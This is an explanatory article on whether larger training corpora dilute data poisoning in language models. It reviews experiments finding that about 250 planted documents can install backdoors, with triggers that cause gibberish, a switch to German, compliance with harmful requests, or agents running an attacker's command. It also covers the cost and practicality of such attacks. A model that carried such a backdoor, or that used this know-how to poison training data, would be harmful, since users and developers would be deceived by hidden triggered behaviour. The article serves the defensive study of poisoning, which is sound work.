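# How the risk of data poisoning depends on the size of the training corpus

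## What data poisoning is, and why a larger corpus seemed to protect against it

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants or alters training data so that a machine-learning model later says or does what the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first known case to 2006, when the target was a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Language models are more exposed because their developers collect text from the open web, where anybody can edit an encyclopedia article or publish a page, and nobody can read all the text collected.

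A larger training corpus protects against some kinds of poisoning but not others, and much depends on whether the clean text covers the same material as the planted text. One would expect broader protection, because a corpus may hold hundreds of billions of words and the attacker's share is perhaps a few hundred documents, which the clean text should outweigh. Early research on poisoned pretraining largely assumed this by stating an attacker's strength as a percentage of the corpus.

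### How a language model learns from documents

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is the unit of text it reads, often a word or part of a word. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that make it up. Wollowski (2024), in *Large Language Models*, describes one round of training, in which the computer runs a batch of several items through the network, averages the errors, and adjusts the parameters according to that average. This adjustment is called a gradient step, after the gradient, a calculation that gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would reduce the error. A planted document directly affects the model only in the steps whose batches contain it, and clean documents determine the adjustments in all the other steps.

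Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict general writing, most of it from the web. A common rule, called compute-optimal or "Chinchilla-optimal" training, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) followed it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens. Under this rule bigger models get bigger corpora, so the effect of corpus size on poisoning matters for each new generation of models.

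Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, partly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as thousands of requests paired with good answers. An attacker can poison the data for either pretraining or post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, consider pretraining the more practical target, because companies often check their post-training data by hand and a pretraining corpus is too large for that.

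Many attacks plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a word, a phrase or a circumstance. NIST gives the early example of BadNets, from 2017, in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to give the new label to any image with the patch. A backdoor is hard to find by ordinary testing because the model behaves normally for anyone who does not know the trigger. Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the planted behaviour appears.

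A poisoner can also attack without a trigger. In one of their four attacks, Zhang and colleagues planted dialogues that favoured one product over another or answered a factual comparison wrongly. They aimed to change the model's answer for every user who asked about that subject.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, where the attacker interferes with the training procedure itself and hands over a finished model. A larger corpus could protect only against an attacker who has to act through the training data.

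### Targeted poisoning and general damage

Targeted poisoning changes the model's response to one subject, task or trigger. Availability poisoning, NIST's term for general damage, makes the model worse at everything. NIST notes that an attacker may have to mislabel a large percentage of the training data to make a classifier worse overall, and the damage then shows up in the standard performance figures. When attackers tried to corrupt Gmail's spam filter in the 2010s, they sent millions of emails. A targeted attack has to change the model's behavior in only one area, and it can leave the standard performance figures almost unchanged.

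The names of attacks can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues call one of their attacks "denial-of-service" because it makes the model produce gibberish, but it is targeted poisoning, since the gibberish appears only after the trigger. When the trigger was absent, they could not distinguish the poisoned models' output from that of clean models by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text.

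Two numbers describe how much poison a corpus contains. The poison count, *m*, is the number of poisoned documents. The poison share is *m/n*, where *n* is the total number of training documents, including the poisoned ones. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) defines the "poisoning rate" as this same ratio. Pretraining researchers often compute the share in tokens instead, since documents vary in length.

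A fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of a larger corpus. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for their smallest model, which had 600 million parameters, and less than a twentieth of that share, 0.00016%, for their largest.

### The case for dilution

The argument that a larger corpus protects against poisoning starts from how averages behave. One false record among *n* moves the average by the size of its error divided by *n*. A salary overstated by $100,000 shifts the mean of a thousand salaries by $100 and the mean of a million by ten cents. With *m* false records, all wrong by the same amount, the shift is that amount times *m/n*, the poison share. The harm to an average is therefore proportional to the poison share, and ten times as much clean data cuts the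 harm to about a tenth.

A trained model is not an average of its documents, but something similar holds for it under certain assumptions. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took up a tool from statistics which estimates how a model's parameters would change if one training record had been absent. The estimate is

change in parameters ≈ (1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹ × *g*

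Here *g* is the gradient of the model's error on that record, which determines the direction and strength of the record's effect on the parameters. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average error over all *n* records curves as the parameters change. If the corpus grows but the mix of data stays the same, *H* stays roughly constant and each record's influence falls as 1/*n*. The combined effect of *m* similar poison records is then, as a first approximation, again proportional to *m/n*.

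The derivation assumes that the error has a single bowl-shaped minimum and that training has reached the bottom of it. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang found that the formula closely predicted the effect of removing single images from a simple classifier of handwritten digits and still gave useful estimates for a small neural network. These results give some support to the 1/*n* factor but fall far short of proving it for language models.

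*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most data-efficient learner needs *k* clean samples to get a given prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly *N/k* poisoned samples in a training set of *N*. Beyond that number, a random draw of *k* samples will probably include a poisoned one. For fixed *k*, the limit grows in proportion to the corpus, which also suggests that a larger corpus can tolerate more poisoned samples. However, this is an upper limit, and the conjecture does not guarantee that ordinary training comes close to it.

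This picture made it natural to report results as shares. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, cite earlier attacks that worked at poison shares as low as 0.001%. They also showed that $60 spent on expired web domains would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images in a dataset of some 400 million captioned images. Zhang and colleagues mainly poisoned 0.1% of pretraining tokens, or a billion tokens in every trillion, and lowered the share to 0.001% and below for the gibberish attack.

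Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. They calculated that well-timed edits to Wikipedia could poison up to 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset. But a fixed share means more documents as the corpus grows. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Their smallest model, trained on about 12 billion tokens, would have required about 7,000. If attackers needed to poison a constant share, every increase in scale would make their work harder, and developers could count a growing corpus as a defence.

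The early pretraining experiments could not show whether attackers need to control a certain share of the corpus or only a certain number of documents. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. In a corpus of fixed size, the share determines the count, so 0.1% is always 100 million tokens and 0.001% is always one million. When an attack stops working at a lower share, the experiment therefore cannot show whether the share or the number of documents was too small.

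### Where the argument can fail

Koh and Liang's formula shows a weakness in the idea that a larger corpus protects against poisoning. They describe *H* as measuring the "resistance" of the other training records. When a record pulls the parameters in a direction that has little effect on the loss for the other records, the resistance is low and the record has more influence.

Take the extreme case, in which only the *m* poison documents have any bearing on some direction. *H* is an average over all *n* documents, so its curvature in that direction is only *m/n* times the curvature *h* that a single poison document contributes. Dividing by it multiplies the influence by *n*/(*m* × *h*). The *n* then cancels the 1/*n* in front, and each poison document has an influence proportional to 1/*m*, however large the corpus. (A fixed penalty on large parameter values, which many training methods include,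 would supply some resistance of its own, and with enough clean data dilution would return.)

A much simpler model shows the same thing without calculus. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) introduce language modelling with a program that predicts the next word by counting how often each word follows a given context in the corpus. In a set of 9,332 sentences put to a restaurant database, for instance, the word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the program gives "want" a probability of 827/2,533, or about 0.33, after "i". Sentences without the word "i" do not affect this probability.

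An attacker might now add 250 poison documents, each containing the same string of characters, found nowhere else, followed by the same continuation. The program would see the planted continuation all 250 times it saw the string, so it would predict that continuation with certainty. Adding a billion more clean documents would not change that prediction, because none of them would contain the string.

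Suppose instead that the 250 poisoned documents contradict what 750 true documents state in the same context. These 750 are competing documents, meaning clean documents that teach a different response in the same situation. The poison is now 250 of 1,000 relevant documents, or 25%. If the corpus grows tenfold and the number of true documents grows with it to 7,500, the poison falls to 250 of 7,750, or about 3%. The attacker would need 2,500 poisoned documents to get back to 25%.

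| Corpus (documents) | Poison documents | Competing documents | Poison share of corpus | Poison among relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 250 | 0 | 0.025% | 100% |
| 10 million | 250 | 0 | 0.0025% | 100% |
| 1 million | 250 | 750 | 0.025% | 25% |
| 10 million | 250 | 7,500 | 0.0025% | 3% |
| 10 million | 250 | 750 | 0.0025% | 25% |

In the last row, the corpus has grown tenfold with text about other things, and the attack is as effective as before. In the counting model, then, the attack's success depends on the number of poison documents relative to the number of competing ones, not on the poison share of the whole corpus. A larger corpus helps only to the extent that it adds competing documents.

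The theory of poisoning is consistent with this when applied to a single subject. If 750 documents in a million bear on a question, a learner drawing at random has to go through about 1,300 to find one. With *k* = 1,300, the Lethal Dose Conjecture gives a ceiling of about 750 poison documents, the same as the number of true ones. NIST similarly reports that the number of poison samples needed to attack one subpopulation of a dataset is proportional to the size of that subpopulation.

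### How far the counting model can be trusted

The counting model is an illustration, and real language models may behave differently. Stanford's *Introduction to Large Language Models* contrasts the simple model, which uses counts, with a large language model, which learns to guess the next word. Jurafsky and Martin explain that counting alone would not work because even the whole web is too small to contain most long sentences often enough to count. A neural network has to generalise from similar contexts, so clean documents that never mention the trigger might still affect what the model predicts after the trigger.

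In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) built sets of rules from counts of short word sequences and compared them with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The rules picked the same most likely next token as the transformers in 79% of cases on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and in 68% on Wikipedia. Counting therefore accounts for much, but not all, of what these networks predict.

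The program also has no threshold, since one document with a new string would fix its prediction as firmly as 250 would. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that 250 documents were enough for a backdoor at every model size they tried, but their attempts with 100 failed.

Clean data can even make poison stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists were written by a copy of the same model that had been told to answer only in German, but they contained no German. Every request in this set included a particular user name, which served as the trigger. After training on these examples alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists to the training data, from requests without that name, the model answered in German on 72% of test prompts that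 mentioned the name and on none of the others.

Their explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poison examples, so nothing in those examples shows which of the two goes with the hidden trait. The clean lists present the task without the name, which shows that the trait goes with the name. Counting cannot reproduce this effect, because in a counting model clean documents either leave the weight of the planted continuation unchanged or reduce it. The effect seems to depend on clean data that closely resembles the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the ordinary number lists with general instruction data, the German answers disappeared. They worked with fine-tuning and did not test pretraining.

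## Pretraining experiments with 250 poison documents

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, in a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker needs a certain share of the corpus or a certain number of documents by planting the same number of poison documents in corpora of different sizes. They found that 250 documents planted a backdoor in every corpus they tried, from 6 billion tokens to 260 billion. This is strong evidence that a larger corpus doesn't simply dilute the poison for one easy kind of backdoor. It is much weaker evidence about harder behaviours, and the largest corpus was small by current standards.

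### How the experiment worked

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on a compute-optimal amount of data, and the two smallest sizes also on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and corpus size, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random positions in the corpus, giving 24 configurations. Because chance affects training, they ran each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

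Dividing the 420,000 tokens in 250 poison documents by the size of each corpus gives the poison share:

| Model | Training data | Tokens | Poison share with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | half | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million | compute-optimal | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | double | 24 billion | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | half | 20 billion | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | compute-optimal | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
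| 2 billion | double | 80 billion | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | compute-optimal | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | compute-optimal | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share in the first row is about 43 times the share in the last, where only one token in roughly 620,000 is poison.

The experiments used the gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues. Each poison document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. Researchers can measure this attack during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study. A model that has only been pretrained will often continue harmful text even without the trigger, so researchers can't tell whether the trigger makes a difference until later training has taught the model to refuse.

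To measure the gibberish, they gave each model 300 clean passages, once with the trigger added and once without, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote next. For a text of *T* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) × sum of log *p* )

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among 50 tokens. In Anthropic's charts of the results, continuations without the trigger stayed between about 10 and 50. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 over that level as a successful attack, since the text was by then visibly degraded.

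### When the models learned the backdoor

With 250 poison documents, the attack had raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training at every model size. It failed in every run with 100 documents.

The models learned the backdoor abruptly. According to Anthropic's charts for 250 documents, the backdoor had almost no effect on any of the four compute-optimal models for the first 45% of training. The effect then jumped in the 2-billion-parameter model, followed by the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models at 55 to 60%, and the smallest model at about 75%. With 500 documents, the effect rose in all four models together, between 25% and 55% of the way through training.

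The 13-billion-parameter model began to learn the backdoor after seeing a similar number of poison documents whether the corpus contained 250 or 500. With 250, it began 55 to 60% of the way through training, when it had seen about 140 to 150 of them. With 500, it began by the 25% mark, when it had seen about 125. The model trained with 250 had read more than twice as much clean text by the time it began to learn the backdoor. This also explains why 100 documents failed, since those runs ended just short of the number at which the larger models started to respond.

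The smallest model was the slowest to learn from the poison, and its final increase in perplexity was also the smallest, at around 240, compared with more than 400 for the two largest models. If clean text had been diluting the poison, the 13-billion-parameter model should have been the slowest, because its corpus was about 22 times the size of the smallest model's.

Early in training, before they had seen many poison documents, the smallest models already wrote high-perplexity text after the trigger, probably because any unfamiliar string disrupts a model that has barely learned to write. This effect soon faded. In the runs with 100 poison documents, perplexity never climbed again, so the later jump in other runs seems to come from the poison.

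### Changing the mixture of poison and clean text

Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published saved copies, or checkpoints, from many points in training. Using a checkpoint avoided the expense of training a model from scratch. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from about halfway through and added poison that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model must keep writing sensible text to do this, so the experiments tested whether the earlier result depended on the collapse into gibberish. They measured success as the percentage of triggered outputs in which the language changed.

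The experiments varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5% over 300 training steps. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 passages, so these shares correspond to about 300 and 15,000 poison examples. Runs with a higher share therefore also ended with a higher count, a problem that the early pretraining experiments shared. To separate the two effects, success was measured repeatedly during training and plotted against the number of poison examples seen so far. The plotted points overlapped, so models that had seen the same number of poison examples had similar success rates, even though those trained at a lower share had seen much more clean text.

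The model needed more poison examples in total when the poison was denser within each poisoned batch. At a given density, it needed about the same number whether poisoned batches came at every step or every fifth step. Poison made up 10%, 25% or 50% of the passages in a poisoned batch, and these batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. Those settings give overall poison shares of 2% to 50%, so the runs at lower shares must have used others. The paper also gives the length of the runs as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another.

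Another experiment tested whether a model is harder to poison after it has been trained on a lot of clean text. Training resumed from checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, using batches made up entirely of poison. The first checkpoint had been trained on about 73 billion tokens and the last on about 298 billion, yet the attack reached a high success rate after about four batches in all three cases. To make the comparison fair, all three runs used the same learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the model is. With Pythia's original learning rates, the number of batches needed was roughly the same, though the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

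Finally, they searched for a simple formula that would fit the Pythia results. The one they selected has no term for the amount of clean data:

attack success rate ≈ 0.0047^(0.37^*β*)

The paper defines *β* as the number of poisoned samples, but the formula gives 14% at *β* = 1 and 90% at *β* = 4, which fits the results only if *β* counts fully poisoned batches. The paper also warns that small changes to the data or to the permitted mathematical operations can produce a different equation, so the formula is best read as a summary of these runs.

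### Why the number of training steps may matter

The result about density led Souly and colleagues to suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poison before it learns the planted behaviour. Because each step averages over a batch, ten poison documents in the same batch strongly influence one update, while ten documents spread over ten batches have a weaker influence on ten updates, each calculated from the parameters left by the previous ones. If learning depends mainly on the number of poisoned updates, most of the poison documents in a dense batch add little. This fits their finding that denser batches required more poison documents but slightly fewer steps. They present the explanation as a hypothesis for others to test.

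It could also explain why the size of the corpus made so little difference. If every model trained with batches of Pythia's size, about 2.1 million tokens, the smallest model's compute-optimal corpus would fill about 5,700 batches and the largest model's about 124,000. If 250 poison documents were placed at random, they would fall into about 245 different batches in the small corpus and almost exactly 250 in the large one. The larger corpus would therefore add clean steps but leave the number of poisoned steps nearly unchanged. Each poison document would also have the same weight in its batch's average gradient, because that weight depends on the size of the batch and not on the size of the corpus.

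On this account, batch size could matter even though corpus size does not, because a poison document makes up a smaller share of a larger batch. The clean steps could also matter if they undid what the model learned from the poisoned steps. Training on clean text that never contains the trigger should have little direct effect on the backdoor, although Souly and colleagues found that the German backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text alone.

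A fine-tuning experiment suggests that long gaps between poisoned steps can matter for some behaviours. Clarke and colleagues trained models on lists of numbers that taught them to answer in German. Adding clean lists raised the rate of German answers up to a point, but the rate fell once a batch contained fewer than one poison example on average. In the pretraining calculation above, the largest model's batches contain an average of only 0.002 poison documents, yet that attack worked. The difference may be that the pretraining documents displayed the planted behaviour openly, whereas the number lists contained no German and carried a much fainter signal.

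### Did larger models make up for the extra clean text?

In the main comparison, the larger models were also trained on larger corpora, so the effects of model size and corpus size can't be separated. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples. The extra clean text might therefore have weakened the poison while the extra parameters made up for it. In that case, the number of poison documents needed would be nearly constant only because compute-optimal training increases model size and corpus size together, and it might not hold for a company that increased one without the other.

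The runs with half and double the data change the corpus size but keep the model the same. The 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after about 150 to 250 poison documents, whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The 2-billion-parameter model needed about 100 to 200, again with no visible effect of corpus size. These results rule out growth in proportion to the corpus, which would have quadrupled the required number between the smallest and largest corpus for each model.

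These experiments do not rule out slower growth. If the required number grew with the fourth root of the corpus, for example, a fourfold increase in data would raise it by only 41%, which could easily go unnoticed within a range as wide as 150 to 250. The evidence for "near-constant" in the paper's title covers a fourfold range of data when model size is held fixed, and a wider range only when model size changes too.

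A more recent paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to the other half of the argument, that the same poison affects larger models more. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The poison was meant to make the agents run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. In the main experiments, every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens with a poison share of 0.1%, so only model size varied. Each agent had 32 attempts at every test prompt, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt contained the command. With a trigger made of ordinary text, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest.

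However, these figures come from models that had been through post-training. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining the planted association through that stage, which is different from learning it faster. If model size has been offsetting some dilution, the dilution should show up in a small model trained on a very large corpus. This matters in practice because many developers now train well past 20 tokens per parameter.

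### Harder behaviours

Producing gibberish is among the simplest backdoor behaviours, because the trigger only has to disrupt the model's output and almost any random text counts as success. Souly and colleagues asked whether more complex behaviours, such as malicious actions by agents, need more poisoned data.

Hu and colleagues tested exactly this kind of behaviour, and 250 documents were not enough. They gave each of their three models a roughly compute-optimal corpus and planted 250 documents, and the final agents never ran the attacker's command. The table shows their results with a rare string as the trigger, again allowing 32 attempts at each prompt:

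| Model | Corpus | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.0% | not run | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | not run | 1.4% | 0.8% |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, they tried 250 documents only with the ordinary-text trigger, and the result was again 0.0%.

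The length of the documents could explain part of the difference. Their 50,000 documents totaled 10 million tokens (0.01% of 100 billion), or about 200 tokens each. So 250 of their documents contained only about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the poison in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But length alone does not explain the failure, because the attack still succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 documents, which contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues used.

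In the column for 50,000 documents, the figure for the middle model is far above the other two. This fits neither theory, since the three figures should be similar if the poison count determined success, and should fall steadily as the corpus grows if the poison share did. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and results vary a lot between runs. At a poison share of 0.1%, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model that differed only in random seed gave success rates between 3.8% and 20.0%. These results show that 250 documents are not enough for every behaviour, but they are too noisy to determine how the required number changes with corpus size.

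The zeros also call for caution because the test only works on a model that has learned to act as an agent. A zero could therefore mean that pretraining never planted the behaviour or that post-training removed it. Souly and colleagues measured their backdoors before any post-training, which makes it easier for a backdoor to succeed.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden action in an agent. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poison examples, even when those examples made up almost half of the training data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poison examples again mattered more than their share. The figure of 250 therefore seems specific to the gibberish attack, while the finding that clean data makes little difference may apply more widely. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly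 argues that the gibberish result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

### When clean text pushes back

The most direct published challenge to the count rule comes from an attack without a rare trigger. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples that made them favour a person, country or religion. Training on 2,000 poison and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 poison and 6,000 clean ones. They concluded that the attack's success depended on the share of poison examples in the training data rather than their number.

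This comparison is not decisive by itself, because if 2,000 examples were already enough for the full effect, adding 2,000 more would change nothing under either theory. A better test would keep the number of poison examples fixed and add clean ones. Still, a commenter on the post offered a plausible reason for the two results to differ. The favourable attitude was supposed to appear in all sorts of conversations, so every clean example would "push back" against it. In the pretraining experiments, the clean text did not contain the trigger, so it did not counteract the poison. This is the distinction between competing documents and other clean text, and it suggests that the pretraining result depends heavily on the trigger being rare. Clean text also seems to counteract general damage to a model, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates the loss of quality on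 clean text to the poison share.

Theorists have also tried to derive the count rule, with only partial success. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a very simple classifier in which the trigger shifts an input by a distance *α* and the poison share is *π*. If the classifier can only weigh fixed features of the input, the attack's success depends on *π* × *α*². If it can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, as neural networks do, success depends on *π* × *α*⁴. If the poison share falls to a hundredth, the trigger must be ten times as strong to compensate in the first case, but only about 3.2 times as strong in the second.

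They describe this as consistent with the experiments on language models. It helps explain why poison can work at very low shares of the training data, but it does not imply that the number of poison documents needed is constant. For a trigger of fixed strength, success in both formulas still depends on the share, so the attacker would need ten times as many documents in a corpus ten times as large. This is probably because clean inputs in their model vary at random in the same direction as the trigger and so always counteract the poison to some extent, whereas clean text that never contains a rare string does so much less.

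### Corpora a hundred times larger

The largest corpus in the experiment had 260 billion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion, nearly 140 times as many. In a corpus of that size, 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each would make up one token in 86 million. The Qwen3 models also had more training data per parameter. Souly and colleagues used at most 40 tokens per parameter in their runs from scratch, while even the largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, had about 150.

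Some descriptions of the result don't mention this gap. A notice from the Oxford research group that co-authored Souly et al. says that 250 documents can plant a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume", which is more than the experiment can support. Anthropic's more careful account says it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow.

If the required number of poison documents grows with the fourth root of the corpus, which the experiments cannot exclude, going from 260 billion tokens to 36 trillion would raise it from 250 to about 860. That would still be a tiny part of the corpus and within reach of a determined attacker. If the number instead grew in proportion to the corpus beyond 260 billion tokens, it would reach about 35,000. Nothing in the experiments points to such a change, but no one has trained poisoned models at that scale to check. Developers therefore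 have little reason to count on a large corpus as protection against the gibberish attack and others like it.

Anthropic argues that attackers have always been limited more by whether they can get text into a particular company's training data than by the number of documents they need. It notes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. But if the hypothesis about gradient steps is right, one long page would be a poor substitute for many short ones whenever most of its text ended up in the same batch.

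Souly and colleagues also argue that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because a larger corpus draws on more sources that an attacker could tamper with, while the number of poison documents needed stays about the same. But a developer may filter a larger crawl more heavily, and the researchers put their 250 documents directly into the training data, so the documents did not have to pass a filter.

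## Fine-tuning experiments with 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can more easily keep the model the same and change only the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues did this over a hundredfold range in fine-tuning, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, compared with a fourfold range in pretraining. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needed barely changed across the fine-tuning range.

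This is better evidence against dilution than the pretraining runs, because a larger model can't have made up for the extra clean data. But the clean data never contained the trigger, and in the main experiment most of it was unrelated to the poison. Fine-tuning studies have also found thresholds from about 15 poison examples to about 1,000, so no single threshold applies to every attack.

### Harmful requests and a switch to German

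The main experiment started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues tried to make it comply whenever a made-up trigger phrase followed the request. Their training sets had three parts: ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful questions with the trigger and a harmful answer (the poison), and harmful questions without the trigger and with a refusal. They trained the model on the data for one pass, in batches of 32, and used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each answer complied. They ran every setting five times and compared the medians.

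The attack success rate rose with the number of poisoned examples, and the size of the dataset made little difference. The backdoor also rarely activated without the exact trigger. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger and none of those that didn't. A similar-looking but wrong trigger failed to activate the backdoor 93% of the time.

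The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Dataset size again mattered little, but this model needed more poison examples than Llama did. The reason might be the training method, the learning rate or the size of the model, but the researchers could only guess because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains models.

In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo was fine-tuned to switch from English to German when a question contained a trigger. The clean data consisted of general questions with English answers, and the poison examples were similar questions with the trigger added and German answers. Training used each example once, with a batch size of one. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poison examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but only 0.05% to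 0.09% of the largest.

A hundredfold increase in data raised the number of poisoned examples required by a factor of 1.8 at most, from 50 to 90. If this number grows as a power of the dataset size, the exponent is therefore no higher than about 0.13. Growth with the fourth root of the dataset size would have turned 50 examples into about 158, so these results rule it out, while the pretraining runs could not. The range of 50 to 90 is rough, though, because most of the results for the largest dataset come from a single run each. Fine-tuning may also not behave like pretraining.

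### What the extra clean data contained

The harmful-request runs are a limited test of dilution because Souly and colleagues added exactly one refusal for every poison example. A dataset with 50 poison examples had 50 refusals whether it held 1,000 examples in total or 100,000, and the rest was harmless instruction data. The poison therefore always made up half of the examples that dealt with harmful requests.

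This corresponds to the case in the counting model where the corpus grows with text about other things. The model predicts no dilution in that case, so the result is consistent with it but is only a weak test. A company's own safety data would probably look different. If refusals made up a constant share of its instruction data, a dataset ten times as large would contain ten times as many refusals but the same 50 poison examples.

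More refusals may not weaken the attack. The refusals don't contain the trigger, so a model can learn to refuse in general and still comply when the trigger appears. Extra refusals might even help the attacker by making it clearer that the trigger separates the two cases, much as ordinary number lists strengthened the backdoor that Clarke and colleagues planted.

The German runs come closer to a real test because their clean examples were the same kind of questions as the poisoned ones, and all taught the model to answer in English. The attack still needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples as the number of clean ones grew from about 900 to almost 100,000. Clean examples of the same task therefore seem to offer little protection against a distinctive trigger.

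Clean examples that contain the trigger should counteract the poison most directly, but neither experiment included any. An invented phrase would never appear in clean data anyway. If the attacker used a common name or an everyday expression, a larger dataset would include more clean examples of it, but we can't tell from these experiments how much they would reduce the poison's effect.

### A formula for the effect of dataset size

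Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the Llama results that includes both the number of training examples, *n*, and the poison count, *β*:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−(0.86^*β*))

With no poison, the exponent 0.86^*β* equals 1 and the formula gives a success rate of 0.86/*n*, which is practically zero. Each additional poison example multiplies the exponent by 0.86, which reduces the influence of *n*. With enough poison, the exponent is close to zero, *n* raised to that power is close to 1, and the success rate levels off at 86%, the highest value the formula allows.

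| Poison examples | 1,000 training examples | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

According to the formula, clean data dilutes the poison, but the effect matters only when the attacker has barely enough poison examples. With 10, making the dataset 100 times larger cuts the attack's success rate to about a third. With 20, the rate falls from 61% to 49%, and with 50 the difference is negligible.

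The formula also gives the number of extra poison examples needed to offset a larger dataset. The success rate depends on *n* only through 0.86^*β* × log *n*. When *n* grows from 1,000 to 100,000, log *n* grows by a factor of 5/3, so 0.86^*β* must fall to 3/5 of its earlier value to keep the success rate the same. That would take log(3/5) / log(0.86), or about 3.4, more poison examples, regardless of how many the attacker started with.

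Squaring the size of the dataset doubles the logarithm of that size, and the attacker then needs about 4.6 more poisoned examples. The paper therefore describes the required number as growing with log log *n*, which is extremely slow.

The formula for the German runs on GPT-3.5-turbo has a similar shape:

attack success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

Here the same hundredfold growth requires about five more poison examples. However, the printed formula predicts 80% success with about 32 poison examples in a dataset of 1,000, while the runs needed at least 50. Rounding could explain the gap. If the 0.9 was rounded from 0.94, the formula gives 54 examples, and the hundredfold growth requires about nine more.

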